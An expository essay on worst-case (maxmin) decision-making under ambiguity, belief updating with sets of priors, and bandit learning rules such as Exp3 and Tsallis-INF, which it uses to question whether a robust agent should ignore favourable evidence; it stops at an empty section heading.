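# Should a worst-case decision-maker learn from favourable evidence?

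## Sets of probabilities, worst-case choice and the problem of evidence

Robust decision theory is the study of how to choose when the decision-maker cannot settle on one probability for each possible event. Economists and statisticians developed most of it, and some machine-learning researchers now use it for agents that act in environments too complex to model fully. A robust agent holds several probability models, without assigning them weights, and picks the action whose worst expected reward across the models is highest.

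The usual alternative is a Bayesian agent, which starts from a single probability distribution (its prior) and revises it as evidence arrives. It chooses the option with the highest expected reward under its current distribution. If an option keeps yielding high rewards, the agent comes to expect more from it and eventually takes it, unless the prior ruled that possibility out. A robust agent may keep refusing the option, and it is hard to say whether that is a mistake.

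### Why hold more than one probability

*Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) begins with a couple, John and Lisa, who want to know their chances of developing heart disease within ten years. Both are 70 and smoke, and they have the same cholesterol and blood pressure. Five online calculators put John's risk between 25% and 53% and Lisa's between 11% and 27%. To average the five figures, the couple would need a weight for each calculator, and it is not obvious how to choose the weights. Heart disease is a fairly easy case because there are many separate patients to learn from. There is much less evidence for estimating the chance of a financial crisis or a revolution.

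In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where probabilities are known or calculable, from "uncertainty", where they are neither. Knightian uncertainty, also called ambiguity, is uncertainty for which the agent has no grounds to assign a single probability.

The best-known illustration is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion. A bet pays 100 dollars if a ball of the chosen colour is drawn. Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on the urn with the known mixture. No single prior for each urn fits this pattern. Kosoy (2024) points out in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that a Bayesian's values for bets on red and black from the same urn must add up to 100 dollars, because the two probabilities add up to one. If people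 value each bet at 50 dollars for the known urn but at less than 50 for the unknown one, their values for the unknown urn add up to less than 100 dollars.

A Bayesian can answer that these people are making an error, since the information about the second urn is symmetric and 50% is the natural prior. This is a decent answer for urns, but Gilboa and Marinacci think the example is misleading because the symmetry makes one prior look obvious. There is no such symmetry in John and Lisa's case.

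### The worst-case rule

Let C be the agent's set of priors, the probability models it treats as possible, and let r(a) be the reward from action a. The worst-case rule, also known as maximin or maxmin expected utility, is then:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a}\; \min_{P \in C}\; \mathbb{E}_P[r(a)]$$

For each action, the agent finds the model P under which the expected reward is lowest. It then takes the action for which this lowest figure is highest. Suppose an urn of 100 balls has somewhere between 40 and 60 red ones, and the agent can either bet 

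on red for a prize of 100 dollars or accept 45 dollars for certain:

- Bet on red: 100 × 0.40 = 40 dollars in the worst case.
- Certain payment: 45 dollars in every case.

The robust agent takes the 45 dollars. A Bayesian with a prior of 50% would bet, expecting 50.

Theorists usually assume that C is closed (it includes its limit points) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members), and they call such a set a credal set. The assumption is harmless because the expected reward under a mixture is an average of the expected rewards under its parts, so adding mixtures cannot make the worst case any worse.

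Under this rule, an agent can do better by randomising. If it may also bet on black, a bet on either colour is worth 40 dollars in the worst case. But if it tosses a fair coin to choose the colour, its chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, so the gamble is worth 50 dollars. A Bayesian never gains by tossing a coin like this, because some fixed choice is always at least as good.

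This taste for hedging is central to the theory's foundations. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived the worst-case rule from six axioms about preferences between "acts", meaning options whose outcome depends on the state of the world. Four of the axioms are common in decision theory:

- The agent can rank any two acts, and its rankings are transitive.
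- Its preferences are continuous, without sudden jumps.
- An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
- The agent is not indifferent between everything.

The other two axioms are the distinctive ones. Uncertainty aversion requires that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either, as with the coin toss. Certainty independence requires that the ranking of two acts stay the same when the agent mixes both, in the same proportion, with an act that has the same outcome in every state. The classical independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any third act, which is too strong for someone who cares about hedging, because a third act may offset the uncertainty in one of the two acts but not in the other.

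Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it behaves as if it had a utility function and a closed, convex set of priors, and ranked acts by their lowest expected utility over that set. The agent's preferences determine the set uniquely.

The theorem shows only that the agent behaves as if they had a set of probabilities, so the set need not list the probabilities they think could be true. Gilboa and Marinacci stress that the set depends on both information and taste. Someone may know only that a probability lies in a wide range, yet act on a narrower range because they are less averse to uncertainty. Gilboa and Marinacci also raise the complaint that the rule seems "almost paranoid" if the set contains everything the information allows, since there is no obvious reason why the true probability should be the worst one for the agent.

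A set of priors can represent ignorance (as with the urn), disagreement (as with the five calculators), or a real opponent who picks the probabilities and wants the agent to lose. Kosoy notes that the mathematics is the same as that of a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The opponent in such a game actually exists, but in the ordinary theory of credal sets the "opponent" only represents caution about what the agent cannot quantify.

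The distinction does not change what the rule recommends for a single choice, but it matters once evidence comes in. A long run of red draws is good evidence about an urn whose contents are fixed, but it may be worthless if it comes from an opponent who wants the agent to grow confident.

### Updating one prior, and updating many

With one prior, the standard way to learn is Bayes' rule. On learning that event B has happened, the agent replaces its probability for any event A with the share of B's probability that A takes up:

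$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

The simplest way to extend Bayes' rule to a set of probabilities is prior-by-prior updating, often called full Bayesian updating. The agent applies the rule separately to every member of the set and keeps all the results.

An example in Kovach's *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2022) shows what this leaves out. Kate, who is saving for retirement, asks three experts whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. She then learns that unemployment has risen, which in this simplified world rules out growth.

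| Expert | Grow | Constant | Shrink | Probability of the news | Shrink, given the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7/12 | 4/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/5 |
| Second | 2/12 | 8/12 | 2/12 | 10/12 | 1/5 |
| Third | 1/12 | 4/12 | 7/12 | 11/12 | 7/11 |

Suppose that Kate, in Kovach's story, can choose between 30 dollars for certain and a bet that pays 100 dollars if the economy shrinks. Before the news, the bet's worst-case value is about 8 dollars, so a robust Kate takes the 30. A Bayesian Kate who gives the experts equal weight values the bet at about 28 dollars, so she also takes the 30.

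The news raises the bet's value under every expert's probabilities. The Bayesian now values the bet at about 38 dollars and switches. Under prior-by-prior updating, the worst case also rises, but only to 20 dollars, and the robust Kate does not switch. If she instead uses maximum likelihood updating, which keeps only the expert who gave the news the highest probability, she is left with the third expert. The bet is then worth about 64 dollars, and she switches.

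So the same set, the same news and the same worst-case rule lead to opposite choices, because the two updating rules treat the experts differently. For the Bayesian Kate, Bayes' rule revises each expert's forecast and also shifts her trust between the experts, from one third each to 5/26, 10/26 and 11/26. A robust agent has no such weights to shift. Prior-by-prior updating only revises the forecasts, so the first expert, who thought the news unlikely, counts as much as before. Maximum likelihood updating drops even the second expert, whose forecast of the news was nearly as good as the third's. Kovach proposes an intermediate rule, a likelihood threshold that discards only the models that explain the data much worse than the best one.

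Dynamic consistency requires that the plan judged best beforehand still be judged best once the evidence arrives. Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, show that this principle justifies Bayes' rule for a single prior, but that it justifies prior-by-prior updating only for sets with a particular structure. They find no consensus on how to update other sets. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, had already given axioms for several different rules. A robust agent's response to evidence therefore depends on an extra assumption that the worst-case rule does not supply.

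### Bandit problems and three kinds of regret

Kate chooses only once, but the question is more pressing when an agent chooses repeatedly. The standard model for this is the bandit problem. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only the reward from that arm. A robust agent that avoids an arm therefore gets no further evidence about it from its own choices. Favourable evidence about that arm has to come from earlier trials or from watching someone else play.

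In the stochastic bandit problem, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. The adversarial version drops that assumption. In *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), an adversary assigns a reward to every arm at the same moment as the player chooses one.

Researchers judge an agent by its regret, the amount by which its reward falls short of a benchmark, so the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. Suppose a steady machine pays 50 cents every round, and a distrusted machine pays a dollar with a probability between 0.2 and 0.9 that may change from round to round. An agent plays the steady machine for 100 rounds and earns 50 dollars. The distrusted machine's probability was in fact 0.8 throughout, and it would have paid out in 83 of those rounds.

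| Benchmark | Benchmark reward | Agent's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best arm for the true environment | 80 dollars | 30 dollars |
| Best fixed arm in hindsight | 83 dollars | 33 dollars |
| Guaranteed value of the true hypothesis | 50 dollars | 0 |

The usual benchmark for stochastic bandits is the best arm for the true environment, which is the arm that someone who knew the real probabilities would play.

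The best fixed arm in hindsight is the single arm with the highest total over the rewards that actually came up. It suits adversarial problems, where there may be no stable probabilities. But, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) points out, which arm is best can depend on what the agent does. The 83 dollars were on offer while the agent was playing the other machine. An adversary that reacts to the agent might have offered far less if the agent had switched.

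The guaranteed value of the true hypothesis is a benchmark from Kosoy's thesis, where a hypothesis assigns each arm a credal set instead of a single distribution. It is the highest worst-case reward that an agent could secure if it knew the correct sets. In the example, the distrusted machine guarantees only 20 cents a round and the steady one guarantees 50, so by this standard the agent has nothing to regret. Kosoy acknowledges that the standard is weaker because it assumes less about the world. If every credal set contains just one distribution, it is the same as the first benchmark.

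The cautious agent loses 30 cents a round relative to the best arm for the true environment, so its total loss grows for as long as it plays. It never loses anything relative to the guaranteed value. Both figures are correct, so whether ignoring good results counts as a loss depends on the benchmark.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a robust agent that stays with one arm even if the other repeatedly gives higher rewards. They call this the correct behaviour under Knightian uncertainty, since an adversary could make the other arm look attractive and then cut its reward once the agent chooses it. Many people would call it a failure to learn.

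## Two slot machines and an agent that ignores the better-paying one

In the experiment by Aryal and colleagues, an agent plays two slot machines that pay either 1 or nothing. The first machine pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Some mechanism picks new probabilities for both machines at the start of every round. The agent knows the two ranges but not how the mechanism works. It might follow a schedule, or an opponent might be running it.

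The robust agent treats every sequence of probabilities within these ranges as possible. At worst, arm 1 pays 0.3 per round on average and arm 2 pays 0.4, so the agent always pulls arm 2, however well arm 1 has been paying. Aryal and colleagues call this behaviour correct.

### Why the worst-case rule forbids a switch

Take a game of T rounds and any policy, meaning a complete instruction for which arm to pull after each possible record of results. The policy may use coin tosses, and the record may include other people's plays. One world that the ranges allow is the one where arm 1 pays with probability 0.3 and arm 2 with probability 0.4 in every round. In that world, each pull of arm 1 costs the agent 0.1 on average. If the policy pulls arm 1 an average of N times there, its expected total reward is:

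$$0.4\,T - 0.1\,N$$

A policy's worst case cannot be better than its result in this one world, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.4T. Always pulling arm 2 guarantees 0.4T, because arm 2's probability never falls below 0.4. Any other policy matches that guarantee only if N is zero.

The worst-case rule therefore rejects even a policy that switches only on very strong evidence. With win probabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, every finite record of wins and losses has some chance of occurring. An agent that waits for a hundred straight wins on arm 1 before it switches will very occasionally see those wins in the bad world too, so its guarantee is slightly below 0.4T.

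Randomising doesn't help either, although it did with the urn. There, a low share of red balls meant a high share of black ones, so a coin toss between the colours was safe. Here, both arms can be at their lowest in the same round. An agent that pulls arm 2 with probability q guarantees 0.3 + 0.1q, which is highest when q is 1. If the two arms' probabilities always added up to 1.1, their ranges would be unchanged, but a fair coin toss would guarantee 0.55.

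The argument depends only on the lower end of each range. If arm 1's range ran from 0.39 to 1, the robust agent would still pull arm 2 forever, giving up as much as 0.6 per round to keep a guarantee that is 0.01 higher per round.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a similar result for a policy maker who must decide whether to replace the status quo. Under the worst-case rule, keeping the status quo whatever the data show is optimal if its lowest value over all possible worlds equals its lowest value over the worlds where it is at least as good as the alternative. Arm 2 meets this condition because arm 1 can be even lower when arm 2 is at its lowest. Montiel Olea and colleagues call the rule "ultra-pessimistic" and trace this criticism to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951.

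In their model, the unknown quantities never change. The slot-machine proof also works with fixed probabilities, because the bad world it relies on is the same in every round. So the worst-case rule can require an agent to ignore evidence even about a stable machine.

### What the changing probabilities add

The proof works without the resets, but they make a large difference to how much an agent could lose by switching. Suppose an agent watches 20 trial plays of arm 1 and then plays 100 rounds itself. It chooses arm 1 for all 100 if at least 14 of the trials were wins, and arm 2 otherwise.

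If the probabilities never change, this policy is almost as safe as arm 2. An arm that pays less than 40% of the time rarely wins 14 trials out of 20, so the policy's guarantee is less than 0.01 below arm 2's guarantee of 40. An agent following the worst-case rule still rejects the policy, but most people would gladly accept that difference for a chance to earn 70.

If the probabilities can change, a hostile mechanism can set arm 1 to 0.7 during the trials and to 0.3 afterwards, with arm 2 at 0.4 throughout. The trials then mislead the agent into choosing arm 1 with a probability of about 0.61, and its guarantee drops to about 33.9. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a forum post on the theory behind the experiment's robust agent, describes the same danger, in which an adversary who knows the agent's policy may hold back at first to teach it a wrong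 lesson and do more harm later.

The resets also make all the updating rules give the same answer, whereas Kate's decision about her savings depended on which rule she used. Suppose arm 1 wins 42 of 60 trial plays. The models that fit this record best are those in which its probability of winning was 0.7 in every round it won and 0.3 in every round it lost. For the next round, some of these models give 0.7 and others give 0.3. Even maximum likelihood updating therefore leaves the range for that round at 0.3 to 0.7, as do prior-by-prior updating and a likelihood threshold.

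With fixed probabilities, a strict enough likelihood threshold would discard the low values for arm 1, and the agent would switch, abandoning the plan that its own rule judged best at the start. The resets prevent this conflict. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *IID*, study agents whose range of beliefs about the next round is the same after every possible history. The resulting set of priors is rectangular, meaning that combining one member's beliefs about the next round with other members' beliefs about later rounds gives another member of the set. Rectangularity makes prior-by-prior updating dynamically consistent, so an agent that plans to ignore arm 1 will still judge that plan best after any run of results.

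Epstein and Schneider also show that such an agent is certain arm 1's average reward will end up between 0.3 and 0.7, but does not expect the average to settle on a single value in that range. It thought a long record of 70% wins was possible from the beginning, and it has no theory about what would follow one.

### What a Bayesian would make of the record

A Bayesian may also ignore the record. Suppose it believes that the mechanism draws each probability independently each round, with all values in the range equally likely. It then expects 0.5 from arm 1 and 0.6 from arm 2, so it always pulls arm 2 and treats a run of wins on arm 1 as luck.

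Epstein and Schneider point out that the two agents fail to learn for different reasons. The Bayesian thinks it fully understands the process and has nothing left to learn. The robust agent doesn't understand how the rounds differ well enough to form a theory about them.

Even a small prior probability that arm 1 pays better can lead the Bayesian to switch to it. Suppose the Bayesian gives a probability of 1% to the hypothesis that arm 1 pays with probability 0.7 in every round, and still expects 0.6 from arm 2. After 42 wins in 60 trial plays, it gives this hypothesis a probability of about 58%, so it expects about 0.62 from arm 1 and switches.

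The robust agent's set already contains this hypothesis, but adding a model to a set can never raise the worst case, so including it doesn't affect the agent's choice. The agent would switch only if the evidence removed the models in which arm 1 is about to stop paying. No record of past rounds counts against those models, because in them past rounds have no bearing on future ones.

The most questionable part of the set-up is Aryal and colleagues' stipulation that past observations are no use for assigning probabilities to the current round. An agent that accepts this obviously shouldn't learn from them. The stipulation makes sense if a capable opponent sets the probabilities, but for an ordinary machine that has paid well for years, it means ignoring good evidence. An agent that is merely unsure whether the past is a guide has no grounds for adopting a set of probabilities in which it never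 is.

### The agents the experiment compared

Aryal and colleagues score their agents by regret against a player who knows the true environment. In a single round, regret is the gap between the chosen arm's probability and the higher of the two arms' probabilities. Regret from choosing arm 2 is greatest when arm 1's probability is at its highest and arm 2's is at its lowest, which gives 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. The greatest regret from choosing arm 1 is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. They find that the robust agent has a lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents.

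The rivals in this test are unusual Bayesians, each certain of one corner of the allowed region, for example that arm 1 pays with probability 0.7 and arm 2 with probability 0.4. An agent that gives a single world a probability of one never changes its beliefs under Bayes' rule, so these agents can't learn either. One that believes arm 1 is better will pull it forever and risk a regret of 0.5 per round.

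The paper acknowledges that point masses are not the only possible Bayesian choice, and that a uniform prior over the allowed region would also recommend arm 2. A Bayesian with that prior who ignored past results would have exactly the same regret as the robust agent. So the result shows that arm 2 is safer than arm 1, but gives little evidence about how robust agents compare with Bayesian ones.

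Aryal and colleagues make the more limited point that a Bayesian needs a prior and the ranges alone don't supply one. That is true, but the robust agent also depends heavily on its inputs. If the lower end of arm 1's range were 0.41 instead of 0.3, the agent would pull arm 1 forever. The simulated results come from a single run for each agent. The paper says they are not meant to demonstrate learning, which it tests separately with a machine that may hide a disaster.

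### Minimising the worst regret

An agent that cared about worst-case regret would instead choose the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible, a criterion known as minimax regret. If it had to pick one arm, it would still choose arm 2, whose largest regret is 0.3 rather than 0.5. But it can reduce its largest regret further by randomising.

Let q be the probability of pulling arm 2. If arm 1 is the better arm, the agent's regret is at most 0.3q, because it loses something only when it pulls arm 2. If arm 2 is better, its regret is at most 0.5(1 − q). Raising q increases one figure and reduces the other, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

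$$0.3\,q = 0.5\,(1-q) \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{0.5}{0.8} = 0.625$$

The worst regret is then 0.3 × 0.625 = 0.1875. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general formula for a planner who can divide a population between two treatments. If each treatment's average result lies between a lower bound L and an upper bound U, the share that should get treatment 2 is:

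$$\frac{U_2 - L_1}{(U_2 - L_1) + (U_1 - L_2)}$$

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives the matching formula for the remaining regret. It is the product of the two arms' worst regrets divided by their sum, here 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.8.

| Policy in a single round | Lowest expected reward | Worst regret against the better arm |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Arm 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
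| Arm 2 with probability 0.625 | 0.3625 | 0.1875 |

The agent can cut its worst regret by more than a third by accepting a guarantee 0.0375 lower. Manski describes the mixture as a way to balance two errors, choosing arm 1 when arm 2 is better and choosing arm 2 when arm 1 is better. The worst-case rule depends only on the lowest possible reward, so its choice is unaffected by the possibility that arm 1 might have paid far more.

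The better criterion depends on the consequences of a low reward. The mixture is reckless if the agent needs an average of 0.4 per round to stay in business, but if 0.3625 would only be disappointing, ignoring everything except the guarantee is harder to justify. In the example where arm 1's range was 0.39 to 1, the minimax-regret agent would pull arm 1 about 59% of the time.

The advantage of randomising depends on when the mechanism sets the probabilities. In the experiment, it sets them at the start of the round, before the agent picks an arm. If it set them after the pick, it would make the other arm better. The mixture's worst regret would then be 0.625 × 0.3 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.375, so always pulling arm 2, with a worst regret of 0.3, would be the better policy even by this standard. Aryal and colleagues defend their agent's caution by invoking an adversary that also reacts to the agent's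 choice, which is closer to a mechanism that acts after the pick than to the one in their formal set-up.

Minimising regret doesn't make the agent learn, either. Suppose the mechanism sets the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.4 in 62.5% of rounds, chosen at random, and to 0.3 and 0.8 in the rest. Both arms then pay 0.55 on average, while someone who always knew the better arm would earn 0.7375. Every policy falls short of that by 0.1875 per round on average, whether or not it uses past results. The minimax-regret agent can therefore repeat the same mixture in every round and ignore the results.

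Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret bounds remain linear, so its total regret may keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. No agent can avoid that on these machines if regret is measured against the better arm in each round. A less demanding benchmark is the single arm that turns out best over all the rounds, and learning rules designed to handle adversaries can approach it even when the probabilities keep changing.

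## Learning rules built for adversaries, tried on the same machines

The worst-case rule rejects every policy that might pull arm 1, even if the policy would lower the guarantee only slightly. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have designed learning rules for slot machines controlled by an adversary, and their results make it possible to calculate how much an agent gives up by following the evidence.

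### How Exp3 chooses an arm

The best-known of these rules is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, assume only that every reward lies between 0 and 1. The agent gives each of the K arms a weight, which starts at 1, and repeats four steps:

1. It turns the weights into probabilities, spreading a small share γ evenly over the arms and dividing the rest in proportion to the weights.
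2. It draws an arm at random with these probabilities and collects the reward.
3. It estimates the reward of that arm as the actual reward divided by the probability of drawing the arm. Its estimate for every other arm is 0.
4. It raises the weight of the arm it pulled, by a factor that grows exponentially with the estimate.

In symbols, if arm i has weight w, probability p and estimated reward x̂ in round t:

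$$p_i(t) = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_i(t)}{\sum_j w_j(t)} + \frac{\gamma}{K}, \qquad w_i(t+1) = w_i(t)\, e^{\gamma \hat{x}_i(t)/K}$$

The third step looks odd because the estimate can be far above 1. Suppose the agent pulls arm 1 with probability 0.05 and arm 1 pays 0.7 on average. The agent sees arm 1 in only one round out of 20, but each win counts as 20, so the estimate averages 0.05 × 0.7 × 20 = 0.7. Dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the agent pulled other arms. The even share γ gives every arm some chance of being pulled, so the agent can notice if a neglected arm improves.

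For a game of 10,000 rounds on two arms, the recommended γ is about 0.009. A win on arm 1 in the first round raises the probability of pulling it from 50% to only about 50.2%. But if arm 1 consistently gives a reward of 0.7 and arm 2 a reward of 0.4, the agent typically pulls arm 1 with a probability of about 79% by round 1,000 and more than 95% by round 3,000.

### The guarantee on the two arms

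Auer and colleagues prove that, with γ tuned to the number of rounds T, Exp3's expected regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight is at most:

$$2.63\,\sqrt{T K \ln K}$$

With two arms and 10,000 rounds, this bound comes to about 310, or 0.031 per round. Always playing arm 2 would pay at least 0.4 per round on average, so Exp3 earns at least 0.369 per round, whichever probabilities the mechanism uses. If arm 1 steadily pays 0.7, Exp3 earns at least 0.669.

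| Rounds | Largest shortfall per round | Guaranteed average reward | Guaranteed average if arm 1 steadily pays 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.098 | 0.302 | 0.602 |
| 10,000 | 0.031 | 0.369 | 0.669 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.397 | 0.697 |

The guarantees in the first row hold for any policy, because neither arm can yield less than 0.3. Exp3's bound doesn't improve on that until about round 960. In a game of 100 rounds, always pulling arm 2 has a much better guarantee than Exp3.

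Ignoring arm 1 is hard to defend in a long game. Over 10,000 rounds, Exp3 gives up at most 310 of the 4,000 wins that arm 2 guarantees. If arm 1 wins at a steady rate of 0.7 and arm 2 at 0.4, Exp3 wins at least 2,690 more rounds than always pulling arm 2 would. Exp3 still ranks below always pulling arm 2 under the worst-case rule, because it guarantees only 0.369 wins per round and arm 2 guarantees 0.4. But an agent can learn from what it sees and still be robust in the ordinary sense of having a good guarantee against an opponent.

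Exp3 also needs less information than the robust agent, which will keep pulling arm 2 even if the ranges are wrong and arm 2 rarely gives a reward. Exp3 chooses arms without using the ranges, which matter only for working out what its bound implies.

The bound covers only the average over many possible runs. Auer and colleagues warn that a single run of Exp3 can have regret of around T to the power 3/4 in a game of T rounds, which is 1,000 for 10,000 rounds. They offer a variant, Exp3.P, whose bound holds with high probability but is useful only for much longer games. Guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.031 per round with 99% confidence takes about a million rounds.

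Auer and colleagues also prove that, for some rewards, every learning rule has regret of at least the square root of TK, divided by 20. Their proof uses one arm that pays half the time and another that pays very slightly more often, and the ranges here allow both.

### Opponents that react and opponents that predict

Auer and colleagues first prove their bound for rewards fixed before the game starts, then point out that it still holds against an adversary who knows the agent's rule and has seen all its past draws. The proof requires only that the reward estimates be right on average, which they are as long as the adversary fixes each round's rewards without knowing which arm the agent will draw in that round.

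If the adversary reacts to the agent, the best arm's total in hindsight may differ from what the agent would have earned by playing that arm throughout. The guarantee of 0.369 still holds. Arm 2's probability is at least 0.4 in every round of every possible game, so its total on the actual record is high enough for the argument to work.

*Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) states the limits on the adversary exactly. It may react to the past and to the probabilities the agent announces for the round, but not to the random draw. If the mechanism can predict the draw, it can set the arm the agent is about to pull to its lowest value and the other arm to its highest. The agent then falls behind the best fixed arm by at least 0.1875 per round, however long it plays, so the regret bound fails.

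Whether Exp3's guaranteed reward also falls depends on the machines. With the original ranges, it doesn't fall if the mechanism foresees only the current draw, because arm 2 still yields at least 0.4 on average whenever the agent pulls it, and Exp3's calculations use only the rewards it collects. If the two probabilities always add up to 1.1, the better arm must average at least 0.55, so Exp3 guarantees about 0.519 over 10,000 rounds, provided the mechanism can't predict the draw. A mechanism that can predict it can hold the agent to 0.4 or less by setting arm 1 to 0.3 whenever the agent is about to pull arm 1, and arm 2 to 0.4 whenever the agent is about to pull arm 2.

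### What a lure costs the agent

The adversary that Aryal and colleagues warn of uses arm 1 as a lure, but the ranges limit how much it can gain. When arm 1 yields 0.7, an agent that pulls it gets 0.3 more per round than arm 2's guaranteed 0.4. When arm 1 yields 0.3, the agent gets 0.1 less than that guarantee. After 100 pulls at 0.7, the agent is therefore 30 ahead, and the adversary needs 300 pulls at 0.3 to erase that lead.

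The agent could leave arm 1 sooner, for example as soon as its average reward there falls below 0.4. After 100 rounds at 0.7 and 300 at 0.3, the average is 0.4, so apart from luck the agent leaves just as its later losses, measured against 0.4 a round, cancel its earlier gains. Exp3 behaves roughly this way because its weights depend on running totals of the estimated rewards. Exp3.S, another rule from Auer and colleagues, reacts faster to a change because it moves a little weight back to every arm each round.

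A lure can still do harm if the agent doesn't collect the good rewards, as in the earlier example where it only watched 20 trial plays and then committed itself for 100 rounds. It can also do harm if the later rounds are worth more. If the stakes rise a hundredfold after the 100 good rounds, the agent loses 10 in each bad round, so three of them wipe out its profit of 30. Exp3's bound grows in proportion to the largest possible reward, so with stakes of 100 the shortfall of 0.031 per round becomes 3.1. Finally, a lure can do harm if one bad pull causes permanent damage, because leaving afterwards doesn't undo it.

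None of these conditions holds in the experiment by Aryal and colleagues, where the agent collects every reward, all rounds have the same stakes, and no pull affects what the agent can do later. So the lure is a poor reason to refuse to try arm 1 in a long game, though it would be a good reason in many other settings.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) reviews work showing that opponents who plan ahead can steer standard learning rules towards outcomes in their own favour, for example in repeated auctions. A learner with a regret bound can lose potential profit this way, but it cannot do worse than the bound guarantees.

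### Testing whether the rewards are stable

Exp3's protection against an adversary increases its regret even when there is no adversary. If the arms have fixed probabilities, a rule such as UCB1, which pulls the arm with the highest plausible average, has regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Against an adversary, UCB1's regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one rule could do nearly as well as UCB1 when the probabilities are fixed and nearly as well as Exp3 against an adversary.

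Their rule is called SAO, for "Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal". It starts by assuming that the machines are stable and looks for signs that they are not. The simplified version for two arms has three phases:

- Exploration: The agent pulls each arm with probability one half until their estimated averages are clearly different.
- Exploitation: It mostly pulls the better arm, but returns to the other with a probability that shrinks as the game goes on.
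- Defence: If the results stop looking stable, it switches permanently to Exp3.P.

During exploitation, the agent checks after every round that the better arm is still ahead by roughly the margin found during exploration. It also checks that two estimates of each arm's average reward agree. One is the plain average of the rewards the agent collected from the arm, and the other uses the same weighting as Exp3. On a stable machine both should be close to the true average, but they can differ if the rewards change while the agent's probabilities of choosing each arm are also changing.

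The difficult part is choosing how strict to make the checks. Bad luck on a stable machine will trigger checks that are too strict, while an adversary can do a lot of damage without triggering ones that are too lenient. The agent also has few observations to check, since it rarely pulls the worse arm. Bubeck and Slivkins show that suitable settings exist. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret of the simplified rule grows with the square root of the number of rounds if an adversary has fixed the rewards in advance. On stable machines, it grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds, divided by the gap between the arms. The full version extends this to more arms and to adversaries that react.

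A mechanism set to cut arm 1's probability in round 5,000 may pass every check until then. SAO doesn't need to rule this out, because the checks limit how much the agent can lose before changing its behaviour.

The method is slow in practice. The exploration phase ends when the estimated gap exceeds 24C/√t, where t is the number of rounds so far and C grows with the logarithm of the length of the game. If C equals the natural logarithm of that length, the agent in a game of 10 million rounds needs about 1.7 million rounds to establish that an arm paying 0.7 is better than one paying 0.4. Bubeck and Slivkins call SAO a "theoretical proof of concept".

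### Doing without a test

Zimmert and Seldin later showed that an agent can get both guarantees without checking for an adversary at all. Their rule, Tsallis-INF, works with losses instead of rewards, so a win counts as 0 and a failure as 1. As set out by Lee and Orabona (2025), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates*, it chooses the probabilities x for round t that minimise:

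$$\sum_i x_i\,\hat{L}_i \;-\; 4\sqrt{t}\,\sum_i \sqrt{x_i}$$

Here L̂ is an arm's total loss so far, estimated as in Exp3. The first term favours the arm with the lowest estimated loss. The second rewards spreading probability across the arms, and because the square root is very steep near zero, no arm's probability ever reaches zero.

This formula produces the right amount of exploration automatically. If the better arm has been ahead by an average of Δ per round for t rounds, solving the minimisation for two arms gives the worse arm a probability of roughly 4/(Δ√t + 2)² once the lead is large. With Δ = 0.3, this is about 3% after 1,000 rounds and 0.4% after 10,000. The probability eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all rounds grows logarithmically, so the total regret does too. If the better arm starts to pay badly, its lead shrinks and the other arm's probability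 rises again, without the agent having to decide that the environment has become hostile.

Lee and Orabona give a short proof that, for two arms, the regret is at most 32√T against an adversary and also at most 256(1 + ln T)/Δ on stable machines. Their note explains why the method works more than how well it performs. They didn't try to make the constants small, and for 10,000 rounds neither bound guarantees anything useful on these machines.

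*Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) improves the regret bound for adversarial machines by making it depend on the best arm's total loss instead of the number of rounds, and keeps logarithmic regret on stable machines. The new bound is much smaller when one arm almost never fails, but it would help less here because even the best arm fails at least 20% of the time on average. *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits* (2026) proves similar guarantees for both kinds of machine when a network of agents learns together.

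### When only part of the world is hostile

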